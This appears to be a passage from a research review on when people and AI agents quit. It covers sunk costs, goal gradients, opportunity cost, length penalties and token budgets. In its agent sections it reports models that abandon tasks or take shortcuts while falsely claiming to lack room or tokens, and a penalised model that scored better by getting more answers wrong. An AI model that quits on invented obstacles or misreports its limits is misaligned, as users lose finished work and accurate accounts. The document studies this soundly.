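Past effort doesn't appear in the formula, but each completed step lowers k, so finishing becomes a better deal as she goes on.

Suppose that a member of the music website values her time and effort at $12 an hour. She expects rating a song to take two minutes, so rating 51 songs would cost her $20.40 and the $25 certificate is worth having. She then realises that each song takes four minutes, which costs her 80 cents. If she has rated 19 songs by then, the other 32 would cost $25.60 and she should quit. If she has rated 20, the other 31 would cost $24.80 and she should finish. After 40 songs, finishing would cost only $8.80. Her greater willingness to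 continue after rating more songs could look like a sunk-cost effect to an observer.

Progress can also make success more certain, which raises p in the baseline rule. *The Influence of Forward-Looking Antecedents, Uncertainty, and Anticipatory Emotions on Project Escalation* examines whether progress affects people's commitment to a failing project by changing how uncertain they feel about it.

The calculation is better at explaining why people near the end don't quit than why they speed up. Impatience can explain some of the speeding up, because people value a free coffee more when it is two days away than a month away.

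### A head start that saves no work

In *The Endowed Progress Effect*, Nunes and Drèze (2006) gave loyalty cards to 300 car wash customers. Half got a card that needed eight stamps for a free wash. The other half got a card that needed ten, with two stamps already on it. Both groups had to buy eight washes, but 34% of the customers with the head start finished their cards, compared with 19% of the others.

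Kivetz and colleagues ran a similar test at the café, randomly giving 108 customers either a 10-stamp card or a 12-stamp card with two bonus stamps. Customers with the bonus stamps bought the ten coffees in 12.7 days on average, compared with 15.6 for the others. The medians were 10 and 15 days. These times cover only customers who finished. If the bonus stamps also kept some less keen customers going, as the car-wash result suggests, those customers probably raised their group's average, so the true effect may be larger.

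The calculation above can't explain this difference. Both groups at the café had ten coffees left to buy for the same reward, so k, c, O and R were the same. Impatience can't explain it either, because the free coffee was equally far away. Kivetz and colleagues argue that people respond to the proportion of the distance that remains,

d = (r − n) / r

where r is the number of stamps the card needs and n the number already on it. A new 10-stamp card has a d of 1, and a 12-stamp card with two bonus stamps has a d of 10/12, or 0.83. This measure would also explain why Hull's rats ran in a similar pattern on long and short runways.

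Customers might instead have been trying not to waste the bonus stamps, which would make this a sunk-cost effect. Kivetz and colleagues asked 118 travellers at a train station to imagine losing a pizza restaurant's loyalty card. Those who imagined having earned two stamps by buying pizzas felt worse about the loss (2.1 on a scale from 1 to 7) than those who imagined having two bonus stamps or none (both 1.7). The researchers conclude that people don't treat bonus stamps as a sunk cost. This is weak evidence, because the ratings were so close to the bottom of the scale that they left little room for a difference between bonus stamps and none, and because the travellers were reporting imagined feelings, not buying anything.

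In another questionnaire, travellers were no more likely to say they would join a pizza scheme with bonus stamps than one without (5.9 and 5.8 out of 10), although those offered the stamps expected to finish sooner. This suggests that the bonus stamps did not simply make the offer look more generous.

Effort can also rise near the end when it can't help. Becker and van der Pligt (2015), in *Forcing your luck*, studied games of chance in the laboratory and on a television game show. In all three studies, people put more effort into trying to win as the end of the game approached. They said afterwards that they hadn't meant to try harder and didn't think it helped. Neither the calculation nor Brehm and Self's idea that people conserve energy predicts this.

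### Money spent or work completed

A project that has used most of its budget is usually also nearly complete. If people are drawn to finishing, many sunk-cost experiments have therefore combined the effect of money already spent with the effect of being close to the end.

In *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, Conlon and Garland (1993) separately varied how much money had been spent and how much of the project was complete. In their first experiment, 582 business students imagined running a company with $10 million to develop a material that hides submarines from sonar. The company had spent $1 million, $5 million or $9 million, and the project was 10%, 50% or 90% complete, though some students were not told one or both of these figures. A competitor's product was either better or worse. Students gave the probability that they would approve the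 next $1 million. The table shows their average answers in per cent.

| Already spent | 10% complete | 50% complete | 90% complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 57.0 | 59.8 | 66.1 |
| $5 million | 58.2 | 70.6 | 76.0 |
| $9 million | 60.7 | 59.8 | 74.6 |

Students were more willing to approve the money when the project was closer to completion, but the amount already spent had no significant effect. Their willingness was much higher when the competitor's product was worse (77%) than when it was better (54%), but both results held in either case.

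Students did become more willing to commit the whole remaining budget as past spending rose, from 37% at $1 million to 60% at $9 million. But a company that has spent $9 million of its $10 million has much less left to commit. In a second experiment, with 226 students and a version of the plane story, Conlon and Garland therefore either left out the budget or kept the remaining budget at $9 million. The effect of past spending disappeared from every measure. The average chance of approving the next $1 million rose from 40% when the plane was 10% complete to 58% when it was 90% complete, but was almost the same whether the company had spent $1 million or $9 million.

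Conlon and Garland suggest that completing the project replaces profit as the goal, and they don't consider this any more rational than a sunk-cost effect. But their results can be explained without a change of goal. The next $1 million is more likely to produce a working plane if the project is 90% complete than if it is 10% complete, so a student who cared only about profit should also prefer to fund the nearly finished project.

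The finding that past spending made no difference has a further problem. At the same rate of spending, a plane that is 10% complete after $1 million should need about $9 million more, while one that is 10% complete after $9 million should need about $81 million more. Students who worked this out should have been much less willing to continue after the larger spending, but they weren't. They may have ignored what the figures implied, or a real sunk-cost effect may have offset the higher expected cost. Conlon and Garland acknowledge that high spending with little progress could suggest serious mismanagement, but they included such combinations to get a strong test.

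Later researchers have not agreed that completion is the only explanation. Moon (2001), in *Looking forward and looking back*, analysed the responses of 340 people and proposed that sunk costs and the need to complete a project push people to continue, both separately and in combination.

Waiting tasks like Restaurant Row can also separate the effect of nearness from that of sunk time, because two waits can have the same time left but different amounts of time already spent. *Sunk cost sensitivity during change-of-mind decisions* (Redish, Abram and colleagues, 2022) reports that in such tasks, the chance that mice, rats and people kept waiting depended on both the time left and the time already spent. If only nearness mattered, the time already spent should have made no difference.

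Ott and colleagues' criticism, that patient individuals are over-represented among those who have waited longest, applies here too. Redish and colleagues replied by changing Ott's model so that the simulated animal accepted every offer. This reduced the selection effect, but the apparent sunk-cost effect stayed just as strong. The result doesn't fully answer the criticism, because impatient animals would still leave first during the wait.

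Redish and colleagues also found that time already spent mattered mainly when the remaining wait was longer than the individual would normally accept. Closer to the reward, the effect mostly disappeared, perhaps because nearly everyone stays then anyway. In a human version of the task, *Sensitivity to Sunk Costs Depends on Attention to the Delay* reports that the time left had a very large effect on whether people stayed, while time already spent had no overall effect of its own (p = 0.74). The researchers still report that people were susceptible to sunk costs, which they tested for by examining how time spent and time left interacted.

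The evidence is therefore stronger for an effect of nearness to the end than for an effect of past spending, though past spending may add to it. In Arkes and Blumer's plane scenario, 85% of students said they would finish the plane, but that figure can't be treated as a measure of the effect of sunk costs alone.

### The middle of a task, and interruptions

Bonezzi, Brendl and De Angelis (2011) argue in *Stuck in the Middle* that motivation can be lowest about halfway to a goal. If effort rose steadily towards the goal, it would be lowest at the start instead. In their account, people early in a task judge each step against what they have done, and people late in a task judge it against what is left. In a task of ten steps, the second step doubles what someone has done, and the ninth removes half of what remains. The sixth step feels like the least progress, because five steps are done and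 five remain, so it changes either amount by only a fifth.

The café customers showed no such slump. They sped up most at the beginning of the card and less after that. Conlon and Garland's students were also more willing to fund a half-finished project than one barely begun. But the café data start only after the first stamp, so they could miss an early burst of enthusiasm, and the students made a single decision about a project they had not worked on.

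People should especially dislike being interrupted near the end of a task. If the member of the music website who has 11 songs left can't come back later, stopping means giving up a $25 certificate to save $8.80 worth of her time. If she can come back, she loses little by stopping, but she may still feel a strong pull to finish. Kivetz and colleagues describe a 1948 experiment in which Brown used a device to stop rats on their way to food and measured how hard they pulled against it. The rats pulled harder when he stopped them closer to the food.

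This pull may also affect when people switch tasks. Payne's students often left a set of letters within seconds of finding a word. If each word is a small goal, the pull to stay is weakest just after they find one.

### When the gradient fails to appear

People need to know how far they have come to show the gradient. Oleg Urminsky, one of the researchers in the café study, told Chicago Booth that the gradient is hard to demonstrate in people because it is often unclear how much progress each step makes. Stamps on a card show people their progress. An anagram has no equivalent, so someone working on one should show a gradient only if something makes her feel close, such as spotting a likely ending.

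Software is hard to inspect while it is being written, and *A Meta-Analysis Comparing the Sunk Cost Effect for IT and Non-IT Projects* describes a "90% complete syndrome", in which a project seems nearly finished when much of the work remains. The manager then doesn't notice that k in the calculation has stopped falling, so one last payment looks worthwhile at every review.

The customers with the unrewarded cards show that the reward also has to depend on finishing. Even when it does, some people don't speed up. Kivetz and colleagues used buying patterns to group the customers who had completed cards. Of these customers, 58% clearly sped up, and another 29% seemed to, but their change wasn't statistically significant. The remaining 13% kept a roughly constant pace.

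A deadline can raise effort in a way that looks like a goal gradient. *Neural and computational mechanisms of effort under the pressure of a deadline* defines deadline pressure as the work left divided by the time left, and reports that higher pressure led people to choose more effortful options. Someone with 20 units of work and 20 days has a pressure of 1. If she does one unit a day, the pressure is still 1 when she has five units and five days left, so she has no reason to speed up. If she instead has ten units left with five days to go, the pressure has doubled to 2. Deadline pressure therefore rises only for people who have fallen behind, while the goal gradient should affect anyone who is getting close to the goal. The coffee cards had no deadline, so deadline pressure can't explain why the café's customers sped up.

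Nearness to a goal can have mixed effects when many people share the goal. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* notes that people donate more often when a campaign is close to its target, and give more if they think their donation will reach the target. But it also reports that social information reduces giving at that late stage.

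## Where the models make different predictions

Someone who gives up on an anagram after five attempts may have something better to do, may have lost hope, or may have found the work too hard. The number of attempts doesn't show which. To tell the models apart, we have to change one thing, keep everything else the same, and see whether she quits at a different point.

### One case under each model

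Suppose that solving the anagram is worth 10 to her (R), each attempt costs 1 in effort (c), and her outside option is worth 0.5 (O). Under the baseline rule she continues while 10p − 1 > 0.5, so she quits once p, her chance of success on the next attempt, is below 0.15. If p starts at 0.40 and falls by a fifth after each failure, it is 0.16 after four failures and 0.13 after five, and she quits. The table shows what happens when one part of the rule changes. (The numbers are illustrative.)

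| Version of the rule | Quits when p is below | Failures before quitting |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.15 | 5 |
| No outside option | 0.10 | 7 |
| Outside option worth 1, effort cost unchanged | 0.20 | 4 |
| Outside option worth 1, effort cost doubles with it | 0.30 | 2 |
| Harder anagram (c = 2) | 0.25 | 3 |
| More important anagram (R = 20) | 0.075 | 8 |
| Easier, less reliable method available | 0.12 | 6 |
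| Bonus of 0.2 for each of five past attempts | 0.05 | 10 |

The two versions with a better outside option show how the theories of effort differ in their predictions. If effort has an intrinsic cost, a better alternative makes her leave one attempt sooner. If Kurzban and colleagues are right that effort is a felt opportunity cost, working on the anagram also feels harder, and she leaves three attempts sooner.

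Under most of the models, difficulty and importance change when she quits, so how hard she works before quitting is more useful for telling the models apart. In motivational intensity theory, she puts 1 unit of effort into every attempt, whether the reward is 10 or 20, and then stops. In the theory of the expected value of control, she chooses how much effort to make. Suppose p is now her chance of success with unlimited effort, f units of effort give her a chance of p(1 − e⁻ᶠ), and each unit reduces the value of the attempt by 1. Her best effort is then ln(pR), which is 1.39 on the first attempt, 1.16 on the second and 0.94 on the third. She then quits, because a fourth attempt would be worth only 0.33. If the reward doubles, her best effort on the first attempt rises to 2.08.

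Compensatory control adds the option of switching to an easier method. In the table, this method takes 0.2 units of effort instead of 1 and has 60% of the usual chance of success. She switches to it after four failures and quits after six, so she persists longer than in the baseline case but does less work on the last two attempts.

The sunk-cost bonus in the table stops growing after five attempts. If it grew by 0.2 with every attempt, it would exceed the sum of c and O after eight attempts, and she would never quit. A realistic sunk-cost model therefore needs a limit on the bonus, or some other factor that eventually makes people quit.

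Suppose the reward comes only after several more steps, the effort and lost alternatives of each step add up to 1.5, and p is the chance that finishing the steps will earn the reward. With four steps left, she needs p to be above 0.60 to continue, and with two left, above 0.30. The threshold with two steps left is the same whether the whole task has four steps or ten. Goal-gradient theorists expect her to be keener to continue in the ten-step task, because she has done 80% of it rather than 50%.

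Self-belief can make her quit later or sooner. If p starts at 0.60 and still falls by a fifth with each failure, she quits after seven failures instead of five. But if her confidence makes each failure count for more, so that p falls by two fifths each time, she quits after three.

Different changes can also lead to the same quitting point. Raising the reward from 10 to 15 has the same effect as removing the outside option, and adding the sunk-cost bonus has the same effect as making the work effortless. Researchers who only record when people quit can therefore fit several models equally well.

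| Model | Should change quitting | Should not change quitting | Gradual or abrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunity cost | Value of the alternatives; share of mental capacity the task uses | Difficulty that uses no extra capacity | Gradual: the work feels harder before she leaves |
| Expected value of control | Reward; how much effort helps; cost of control | Past effort | Gradual fall in effort, then an abrupt exit |
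| Motivational intensity | Difficulty, once it exceeds what success is worth | Extra importance, when the task is already worth doing | Abrupt |
| Compensatory control | Demand beyond what she can handle by lowering her standard | Extra demand that an easier method can absorb | In steps: the standard falls first |
| Search and stopping rules | Results so far; cost of looking; time left | Past looking that taught her nothing | Abrupt, at a threshold |
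| Expectancy and self-efficacy | Her believed chance of success | The true chance, if her belief stays the same | Gradual loss of hope, then an abrupt exit |
| Sunk cost | Time, effort or money already spent | Whether that spending is evidence about the future | Gradual: leaving gets harder with each attempt |
| Goal gradient | Share of the task left | Amount spent, at the same share | Gradual, strongest near the end |

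More than one model may be right. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* proposes that the weight of each cost depends on the situation. Opportunity cost is high when people can choose between several attractive activities, and close to zero when only one response would save their life. This is plausible, but researchers can test it only if they decide in advance which cost should dominate in a given task.

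### The past, when the future is the same

If two people have the same reward, remaining work and odds of success, a sunk-cost bonus makes the one who has worked longer more likely to stay. The cleanest test would prevent people from quitting for a random length of time, then give everyone the same remaining wait.

No one seems to have run this test yet. Ott and colleagues only simulated their version of it, and Redish and colleagues replied with data from the original kinds of task. Arkes and Blumer did randomize how much customers had spent, by discounting theatre tickets, but those customers were not in the middle of a task.

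Redish and colleagues compared Ott's model with the behaviour of 208 mice. They used how consistently each mouse accepted or refused offers to estimate how much its patience varied between offers. When the model matched the size of the apparent sunk-cost effect, it mispredicted how the remaining time affected mice that had just started waiting. This is evidence against that particular model, though the mice may have differed in patience in some way it leaves out.

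People also favour goals they have already made progress on when they would lose nothing by switching. In *Building momentum*, Aenugu and O'Doherty (2025) had people collect sets of seven matching tokens, with points only for complete sets. In each round, players chose which of three kinds of token to try for. One kind was easier to get (an 80% chance against 20%, for example), and the easy kind changed every 30 rounds. Players kept their unfinished sets when they switched, so they had no loss to avoid. Yet they still chose the fullest set more often when a forward-looking player would have chosen another. Telling players the odds, but not which kind was easy, reduced this tendency without removing it.

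Aenugu and O'Doherty fitted several models to the same decisions to stay or switch. All the models allowed for a habit of repeating recent choices. One estimated how soon each set would be complete, one added a pull towards past progress, and one followed the best recent odds. A momentum model, which values a set at roughly the share completed multiplied by the recent rate of progress, fitted best. But the first two models also reproduced the main patterns reasonably well, so the researchers ran another experiment with sets of four, six and eight tokens.

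A player with two tokens out of four and six out of eight needs two more for either set, but has completed half of one and three quarters of the other. The forward-looking model, fitted to the players' choices, predicted that they would prefer the shortest set, but they did not, and the momentum model again fitted best. This is good evidence that people don't look only at the distance left. It can't separate a goal gradient from a sunk-cost effect, however, because a player with six tokens has usually done more work than one with two. Giving players some of the tokens for free, like the bonus stamps on the coffee cards, would help separate the two effects.

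### Alternatives, when the chance of success is the same

To test whether alternatives change effort itself, researchers could give everyone the same puzzle and the same odds, randomly vary what else they can do, and let them leave at any time. They would check whether a better alternative changes only when people leave, or also how hard the puzzle feels and how well they do it. Researchers have run only parts of this experiment. The students in Embrey's study could not leave during a trial. Those in Payne's study could, but their alternatives were too similar for a strong test.

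Holton, Grohn and colleagues (2024), in *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention*, separated the value of the current goal from that of the alternatives. Thirty people filled nets with octopus, crab or fish over several turns and earned a reward only for a full net. The amount of each on offer changed independently, and switching to another kind meant emptying the net. Of the models the researchers compared, the best simulates future offers and picks the kind likely to fill the net soonest. But people stayed with their current kind longer than this model would have, and this tendency grew as the net filled.

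Both better alternatives and worse offers for the current goal made people switch. Both mattered less as the net filled, but the influence of the alternatives faded faster. The baseline rule could fit this result if people gave O less weight as they neared the goal. The experiment measured choices, not how hard people worked, so it doesn't settle whether effort is an opportunity cost.

People may also misjudge what an alternative is worth. Sukhov, Dubey and colleagues, in *When to Keep Trying and When to Let Go*, gave 3,632 people 100 presses of a button that yielded a point with a fixed but unknown probability. They could swap it for a new button at any time without penalty, but they could not go back. A new button is worth more when many presses remain, because a good one can then be used for longer. After three successes and one failure, for example, the best strategy is to swap if at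 least 39 presses remain and to stay otherwise.

People responded fairly sensibly to a button's record, but not to the number of presses left. With middling buttons, they were slightly more likely to swap near the end, when they should have been less likely to. They also kept about half of the buttons with two more failures than successes, although the best strategy was to drop all of them. The tendency to stay was probably somewhat stronger than these results show, because the analysis left out people who had stuck with a very bad button for a long time.

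Sukhov and colleagues suggest that people may stay too long because of optimism, sunk costs or neglect of opportunity costs. In the baseline rule, these correspond to a p that is too high, a bonus for past presses and an O that is too low. The same game could separate these explanations. Telling people the button's true odds would remove optimism about it, and letting them take over a button with somebody else's record would remove their own sunk cost. If they still stayed too long after both changes, they would probably be undervaluing the next button.

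Another approach is to let people remove the alternative themselves. In *Conquering the inner couch potato*, participants could commit in advance to a large reward that required effort or waiting, which ruled out a smaller, easier one. They often did so, and it helped them get the large reward. They may have committed because removing the smaller reward removed the opportunity cost of pursuing the large one, or because they wanted to guard against a failure of willpower. Both explanations predict that commitment helps, so the researchers modeled the choices separately under each.

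### Effort just before leaving

The models differ most clearly in their predictions about the last few attempts before people quit, when people may keep up their effort, gradually reduce it or switch to an easier method. To compare these predictions, researchers would need to measure effort on every attempt in a task that people are free to quit.

Researchers would also have to line up the data by the moment each person quits. Suppose ten people all work at full effort, and one quits at the end of each minute. If those who have quit count as zero effort, the group's average falls by a tenth of its starting level each minute, even though nobody slowed down before quitting. Lining up the data by quitting time would show that each person's effort stayed constant until they quit.

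None of the handgrip or word-puzzle studies described earlier did all of this. Stanek and Richter measured force on every trial, but participants who stopped squeezing still had to sit through the rest. Payne and colleagues let students leave and recorded the words they found, which depend on luck and skill as well as effort.

### Traits, when the situation is the same

If traits matter, people facing the same odds, rewards and alternatives should still differ in when they quit, and those differences should last. They seem to last within a single task. In the fishing game, the tendency to stay too long correlated at 0.76 between two sessions, but with only 30 people, the true correlation could be as low as 0.25.

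*When to quit* compared people with depression and controls on a task in which the best time to quit was after three seconds. When people waited at all before quitting, those who had attempted suicide stayed an average of 2.79 seconds too long, compared with 2.20 seconds for controls. Individual averages varied by about 1.5 seconds within each group, so group membership would be a poor guide to how long a particular person waits.

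Persistence measured in a task can predict success in that task well. *The Role of Reinforcement Learning in Pragmatic Reasoning Tasks* describes a study by Cheyette and Piantadosi of Raven's matrices, a test in which people complete visual patterns. Persistence, measured from response times, explained 42% of the variation in scores, and ability explained as little as 3% more. But the response times came from the same test as the scores, so this isn't evidence that people who persist on this test also persist elsewhere.

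Purohit and Srivastava (2026), in *A Metacognitive Appraisal of Quitting in Chess*, studied quitting outside the laboratory by analysing when 218 online players resigned their games. Players who were doing badly were more likely to play on against stronger opponents and in higher skill brackets. A history of resigning predicted more resignations, although a recent resignation could make the next less likely. These are correlations, and a player's history may reflect how often she reaches hopeless positions as well as how readily she gives up. The analysis also excluded players who never resigned, who may have been the most persistent.

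A stronger test would measure people's traits in advance, then give them several tasks with randomly chosen odds of success and alternatives. The traits would add information if they improved the model's predictions for tasks that the researchers had not used to build it. Määttänen and colleagues did not vary the odds or the alternatives in their six tasks, so their results can't show whether a persistent person expects to succeed, has little else to do, or keeps going longer than others who have the same odds and alternatives.

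## What effort and opportunity cost could mean for an agent

A person who works on an anagram for another hour loses an hour of her own time. When an agent works on a failing test for another hour, the user waits and somebody pays for the computation, but it isn't obvious that the agent loses anything. So c and O in the baseline rule need a new interpretation before the models of quitting can apply to agents.

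### Who bears the cost

| Candidate for c | Who bears it | How it could affect the model's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | The provider, whose chips do the work, and the user who pays the bill | A running count in the text, or training that penalises length |
| Time | The user, who waits | A clock or a deadline in the text |
| Money | The user or the developer | Prices or a remaining budget in the text |
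| Space in the context window | The user, if too little room remains to finish the task | The length of the text so far, a warning from the harness, or training on long tasks |
| Length penalty | The model, as lower reward, but only during training | Habits that remain after training |

A cost can affect a model's choices only if it appears in the text the model reads or if training has built it into the model's behaviour. For example, a test that fails after an hour can produce the same text as one that fails after a second. The agent can't take the hour into account unless the harness reports the elapsed time.

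Kraishan (2026), in *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, shows that a token limit can fail to reach the model. Kraishan requested limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens for four reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, using a setting sent to the provider rather than the prompt. DeepSeek-R1 exceeded the lowest limit in 79% of calls and Qwen3 in 52%. GPT-5.1 used 116 to 118 tokens whatever the limit, because the service converted all three limits into the same level of effort. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed within its limits, but its average rose only from 437 tokens to 620 as the limit rose eightfold. The questions were short management decisions and may have needed little more reasoning.

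### Whether an agent has an outside option

The person with the anagram can give up and still have an evening she values, but an agent that ends its only task has nothing else to do. Its O is therefore just the reward for quitting, which is zero in the simplest training scheme. If c is also zero, then under the baseline rule the agent should continue as long as it has any chance of success.

Developers can create an outside option by letting the agent decline the task, hand it to a person or start another one. In *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?*, for instance, Cheng, Cai and colleagues (2026) told agents to respond with STOP if the tools they needed were missing. But such an option competes with continuing the task only if the prompt or training gives it some value.

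An opportunity cost also requires a resource that two activities share. Suppose an agent has 100,000 tokens for a list of bugs and usually fixes one per 20,000 tokens. Spending 10,000 more on a difficult bug is worthwhile only if they give the agent a more than 50% chance of fixing it. If no other bugs are left, those 10,000 tokens have no opportunity cost.

Within a single task, the context window is the closest match to the limited mental capacity in Kurzban and colleagues' model, because output from a failed approach takes up room that later steps may need. The provider also has an opportunity cost, since its chips could be serving another customer, but the language model usually has no information about who else is waiting.

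### The value of thinking further

Rational metareasoning is a theory of how much to think before acting, which the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald developed in 1991. The value of a further computation is

VOC = E[value of the best action afterwards] − value of the best action now − cost

where a computation could be a line of reasoning or a check. *Learning to select computations* (2017) gives the stopping rule: when no computation has a positive value, stop thinking and take the best action.

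Suppose an agent has two possible fixes for a bug, A and B, and can submit only one. The right fix earns 10 points. A has a 60% chance of being right, so submitting it now earns 6 points on average. A check would point to the right fix 80% of the time, so following its result would earn 8 on average. The agent should run the check if doing so takes 1 point off its score, but not if it takes off 3.

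If A instead starts with a 90% chance of being right, a single check has no value, even if it takes no time or effort. After a result that favoured B, A would still have a 69% chance of being right, so the choice would not change. Two results favouring B would change it, so the full definition also counts the best computations that could follow.

Working out the value of thinking also takes computation. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) argues that with a good reasoner, perfect metareasoning would probably do worse than none, because it would use more computation to reach the same solution. One way to avoid this is to settle the trade-off between computation and solution quality during training.

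De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, scored each piece of reasoning by how much it raised the log probability of the correct answer, minus a fixed penalty per token. Their models wrote four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained them further on those that scored above average. One model then averaged 146 tokens of reasoning, compared with 215 after training that rewarded only correct answers, and was about as accurate. It didn't calculate the value of each step as it worked, and it couldn't have used the same formula to do so, because the formula requires the correct answer.

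*Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) uses the same theory to explain why people make so many errors yet solve so many kinds of problem with little computation. People can't choose the limits of their brains, but the researchers in De Sabbata's experiments chose the penalty for each token.

### Costs that training builds in

A more common method is to subtract a length penalty from the reward. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) describes a standard version in which a correct answer of L tokens receives a reward of 1 − γL. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer receives 0.8 at 2,000 tokens and 0.5 at 5,000. A wrong answer receives zero at any length, so abandoning a hopeless attempt early does not increase the reward.

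Penalizing tokens in wrong answers as well as right ones can make giving up score higher than trying. In *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small Llama model lost 0.005 points for every token. After 50 training steps, its answers to school maths problems had shrunk from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. Its average score still rose from about 0.15 to 0.21, so thinking less and getting more answers wrong was the better policy under that reward.

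*Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for one that runs over the length limit, with a separate adjustment for length. Suppose a model near the limit will either finish correctly or run over. Leaving the adjustment aside, it should go on only if its chance of finishing is above one half, because it can stop and give a wrong answer for a reward of 0.

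Penalizing every step equally also does the most harm on hard problems, where each step is less likely to lead to success. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) found that this severely reduced accuracy on difficult benchmarks such as AIME, a mathematics competition for American school students. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) therefore reduces the penalty for correct answers to problems the model rarely solves.

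Researchers disagree about whether the penalty itself causes the loss of accuracy. In *JustRL* (2025), a penalty on the last 4,000 tokens before the limit held a model's AIME score at 50%, against 55% without it. The model's outputs also became much less varied, which suggests that it settled on short answers before finding out what worked. NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) attributes the loss to poor optimisation instead, and reports cutting output by more than 70% with better accuracy than earlier methods. If NVIDIA is right, a model can write much less without giving up any sooner on what matters, so a fall in tokens alone doesn't show that it has become less persistent.

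Training may not give a model a stable trade-off between using more tokens and getting a better answer. When *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) rewarded a Qwen model for short answers, the model's reasoning got shorter at first and then longer again, mostly because its wrong answers got longer.

The closest evidence on persistence comes from an agent trained to judge code. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) reports that under a constant length penalty, the agent's median number of turns fell from 10 to 7 and one of its success rates fell from 62.3% to 59.1%. To avoid this, the paper's preferred method penalises a long attempt only if it scores highly and at least a quarter of the attempts at the same problem share the top score, so failed attempts and rare successes on hard problems are not penalised.

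### Costs that the agent can read

Developers can also state the cost in the text the agent reads. According to *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025), agents that can see how many tool calls they have left choose different strategies for large and small budgets. In a case study, Gemini 2.5 Pro without this information used up its budget on one direct search after another and failed to answer the question. The case study doesn't show how often this happens.

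An agent that knows its budget must still estimate how much the task will take. *BAGEN* let five models work without a limit in four environments, then replayed each run turn by turn. At each turn, it asked the same model to estimate a range for the tokens or other resources it still needed, or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and environment, the models underestimated what they needed more often than they overestimated it. In runs that eventually failed, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget.

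Even these estimates were useful. Stopping at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% and 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but would also have lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This suggests that a model can have information about when to stop without using it. It isn't evidence that the agents ignored a known cost, because nobody had asked them for estimates during the original runs.

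DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, tested whether a stated cost changes decisions. By "escalate" they mean handing a decision to a human, which has nothing to do with escalation of commitment. If handing over costs h and a mistake costs w, the model should hand over whenever its chance of being right is below

1 − h/w

In the experiment, a model made a prediction, such as whether a lender had approved a loan. The prompt included a simple rule for such cases and how often that rule was right. The model then chose between acting on its prediction and handing the case over. When no costs were stated, the estimated accuracy at which a model would hand over half of its cases ranged from 53% to over 100% across eight models, so some models would hand over most cases even if they were sure to be right.

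The researchers then told two of the models that a wrong answer is four times as bad as handing over, so the correct threshold for acting was 75%. The table shows how often each model made the right choice between acting and handing over.

| Model | No cost stated | Cost stated | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

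Stating the cost by itself had no effect on Qwen but did affect the other model, although the article's introduction says it has no effect. Both models did best when they were told the cost and had more room to reason, but the tests with extra reasoning used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the others.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also trained Qwen on worked examples of the cost calculation. After that, it chose correctly almost every time, even for film recommendations, which were not in its training data. But it had not learned to judge its own p. When they removed the accuracy figure from the prompt, the model made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time when mistakes were four times as costly as handing over.

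### Behaviour near the context limit

A model may also respond to a limit it hasn't reached. Cognition's *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) reports that in Devin, the company's coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it seemed to treat its context window as nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Cognition solved this by switching on a window of a million tokens but capping use at 200,000. The cap still limited the agent's usable space, so the apparent limit must have caused the problem. This is a company's account of adjusting its own product, and it gives no figures for the effect.

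Anthropic, which makes the model, saw the same behaviour. Summarising the earlier work to free up space didn't reliably stop it, so the company's engineers cleared the context window and gave notes to a fresh agent. The next model they used, Opus 4.5, mostly didn't have the problem. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this case to warn that assumptions built into a harness can go out of date as models improve.

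Engineers call this behaviour "context anxiety", though the name describes what the model does and writes, not a known feeling. In *Lost in Context*, Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) looked for it in six models attempting the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. They counted a failure as anxiety-driven if the model gave up and claimed it lacked the capacity or tokens to finish. The share of such failures ranged from 5.1% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73.4% for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

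Models that expressed this worry overestimated the tokens they needed by about 24%, while the others underestimated by 19%. In the baseline rule, an overestimate would be a c that is too high. But the models gave their estimates after they had finished, so giving up may have led to the overestimates. Some of the worry may also have been reasonable. The largest puzzles take 4,095 moves. At ten tokens a move, writing the moves out once in the reasoning and again in the answer would take about 82,000 tokens, and the researchers put typical output limits at 60,000 to 128,000.

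A training experiment is better evidence that the behaviour can change. Igbinedion and colleagues trained another model on correct solutions that didn't mention running out of room. On seven-disk puzzles, which this training left out, the rate of detected anxiety fell from 0.63 to 0.34. Accuracy rose only from 3.3% to 6.7%, or from one puzzle to two out of 30.

### What would count as an effort cost

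A direct test could adapt Westbrook's pricing method, using points instead of money and a long and a short task instead of a hard and an easy one. If a model gave up points to use fewer tokens, even though the prompt set no penalty for using them, that would suggest a built-in aversion to using tokens. The two tasks would need equal chances of success. Longer work leaves more room for mistakes, so a model might otherwise choose the short task to avoid mistakes rather than effort.

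Researchers would also have to distinguish a cost per token from a habit of writing short answers. A model with such a cost should write more when success is worth more, and quit sooner when it has a better alternative. A model with only the habit would do neither. To test whether a length penalty produces such a cost, researchers could train two copies of a model that differ only in the penalty, then compare their choices on tasks neither saw in training.

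These tests measure what a model gives up to avoid work, so they don't require it to feel effort. A model's statement that a task is exhausting is much weaker evidence, because the model has learned from text by people who say such things.

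## Agents that stop too early or continue too long

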